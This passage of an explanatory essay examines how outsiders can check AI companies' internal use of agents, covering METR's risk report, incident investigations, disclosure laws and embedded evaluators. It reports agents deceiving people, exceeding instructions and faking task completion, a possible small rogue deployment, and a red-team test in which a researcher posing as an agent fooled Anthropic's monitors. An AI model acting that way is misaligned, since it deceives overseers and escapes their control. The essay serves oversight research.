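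Even these comparisons used ChatGPT conversations, which include far fewer agent sessions than Codex does. Researchers could replay public logs of coding agents instead, but Williams and colleagues say someone would first have to test whether such data predict real agent behaviour. OpenAI could do this by replaying public coding sessions with a new model and comparing the results with those from its staff sessions. It could then publish the size of the error without releasing any private code.

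### METR's assessment of four companies

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the research organisation METR, assessed the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving.

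METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to stop.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) doesn't seem to be based on a representative sample of staff sessions. Its evidence included the companies' accounts of how they used agents, incidents they had reported privately, public reports and METR's own tests. It doesn't mention raw records of staff use, though METR may have seen some. Without a random sample, METR couldn't estimate how often agents misbehaved in ordinary work, and it had to rely on the companies to notice and report incidents.

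METR relied on incidents and on cheating during its own difficult tasks, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations or tests written to check whether models tend to misbehave. It found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But it knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, of an agent taking extreme action to gain long-term power.

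A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. The researcher acted as a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Ordinary records may never show how well the monitors hold up against such an attempt, since most agents aren't trying to defeat them.

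The companies couldn't veto the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledges that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability:

- Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part and then left.
- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details disappeared without any notice.
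- METR depends on good working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but doesn't appear to have published a second report by late November. Its newer agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are separate from this exercise, and each covers only one company.

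### When investigators get the raw records

METR had much more direct evidence when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. It could therefore examine directly how agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated, rather than rely on OpenAI's summary. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR reported that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions.

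*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes making this kind of access routine. Companies would keep logs of their agents' activity, system documentation, and information about the agents' tools, and give these to incident investigators on request. An investigator could then check, for example, whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or whether a tool gave it false information.

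Like other case reports, these records would help explain known failures but wouldn't show how common they are. Investigators would also need the company to agree to the request.

### Checking what companies publish

A company's public report can mislead even if every figure in it is correct. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

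METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public couldn't have made this criticism without those figures. METR's disagreement was mostly about how Anthropic had reached and presented its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes METR as questioning the risk report's methodology but agreeing that the risk was low.

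An outside reviewer who reads both versions can therefore correct some misleading wording. But if both versions rest on the same selective sample of sessions, comparing them won't reveal that. The reviewer would need to choose some of the sessions independently.

### What does the law require?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of their own models. Developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks. A company could meet both requirements without replaying any staff sessions, and these provisions don't give outside researchers access to records of those sessions.

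New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

Companies can sign a European Union code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline requirements of both SB 53 and the European code. The framework covers risks including loss of control, which is highly relevant to internal agents. But it is less clear how far European law applies to a model used only inside the company that developed it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out arguments on both sides.

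A draft of the European code asked companies to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root causes. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU hadn't yet explained how companies should do this analysis or what information they should use. If a company analyses only its own summary of an incident, it may miss causes that a complete trajectory would show.

thezvi relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements its main safety policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. A company can therefore describe how it manages a risk without committing to a limit that an outsider could check.

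Courts may eventually force companies to reveal more. When California sued OpenAI, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. But a lawsuit usually comes after something has gone wrong, so it is a poor substitute for checking a model before staff use it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that this oversight is voluntary and that companies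 still have considerable control over what outsiders can examine.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. The risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its internal use. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't check this.

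The negotiations showed that the promises would be hard to carry out. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October because they feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Under one proposal, company employees would observe the evaluators at work, which could make staff less candid.

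The resulting agreements differ considerably:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with access similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, including during internal use | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Access to staff is restricted, and publishing what they say requires confirmation |
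| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model from different stages, transcripts and monitoring records | The first phase covers only that training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results for six weeks | No public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers working within OpenAI | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

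Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic gives its less established evaluators less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, needs approval to publish.

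This arrangement seems better suited than the others to studying ordinary staff work, because METR can use many of the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. But METR can't examine customer conversations, and Anthropic hasn't published a plan for it to take a random sample of staff sessions.

Apollo Research is the evaluator at OpenAI most directly concerned with internal use. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists internal use as one of four areas. According to thezvi, the access OpenAI has described for the first stage includes "flagged behaviors". If the evaluators see only flagged sessions, they can't learn what OpenAI's monitors missed, though they may receive unflagged sessions in a later stage.

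Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The review could reveal important gaps in purpose-written tests.

### Do evaluators have enough freedom?

OpenAI's agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised, according to several researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to speak to employees. Employees who notice a problem may discuss it with colleagues without formally reporting it, so those conversations could help evaluators decide which sessions to examine.

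If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. thezvi adds that Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. That protection is useful, but readers still won't learn what the employee said.

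OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This kind of work also has no agreed standards yet. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings, which other companies could adapt or criticise.

The announcement came after OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack and a core contributor to the deployment simulation study. He said OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. thezvi reports that the stated reason for the firings was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make other employees less willing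 to help evaluators.

Evaluators may also have financial reasons to avoid upsetting a company. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work. The two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but its pilot showed that an unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company's goodwill.

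### Which kind of access would help most?

No single kind of access protects private records and also lets outsiders check everything they need to:

| Option | What outsiders could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published forecasts checked later | Whether the company predicted its own measurements accurately | The company produces both numbers |
| Evaluators inside the company | Whether the records support the company's claims | The company chooses the evaluators and limits their access |
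| Queries on data that stay inside | How many sessions match an outsider's description of a fault | Outsiders can't tell whether the matches are correct |
| Donated transcripts | How different models behave on the same real conversations | Donors may differ from other users, and AI company staff can rarely donate their work |

Outsiders need the least access to check published forecasts, which have already revealed large errors in OpenAI's chat replays. But an outsider comparing the predicted and observed rates can't tell whether the company chose a lenient grader or left out some of the traffic. When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders may not even know it was deployed.

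In a query system, an outside evaluator could write a grader to detect agents that switch off monitoring without permission. The company would run it on every staff session from the previous month and return only the number of matches. Such a system would be especially useful for customer conversations, which METR can't read even with its broad access at Anthropic. Similarly, OpenAI's WildChat study checked public forecasts against private conversations and released only the totals, but OpenAI's own researchers chose the questions and ran the checks.

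When a grader looks for a rare fault, many of its matches might be false alarms, so someone independent would still have to read a sample of them. The company would also have to block very narrow queries, since even a count of the sessions that mention a particular unreleased model could reveal a secret.

Donated transcripts are the easiest material for other researchers to reuse. A university could give the same conversations to models from several companies and let anyone examine the replies. Researchers can also use the transcripts as a starting point for re-creating tasks, but they leave out unpublished research and work done on an AI company's own computing cluster.

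The most informative arrangement would probably combine forecasts with evaluators inside the company. Before giving staff a new model, the company would submit its forecasts and graders to the evaluators. A month later, the evaluators would draw a random sample from the complete list of staff sessions, run the same graders on it, and read some of the flagged and unflagged sessions. They could then publish the predicted rates, the observed rates and the graders' estimated error rates without releasing any transcripts.
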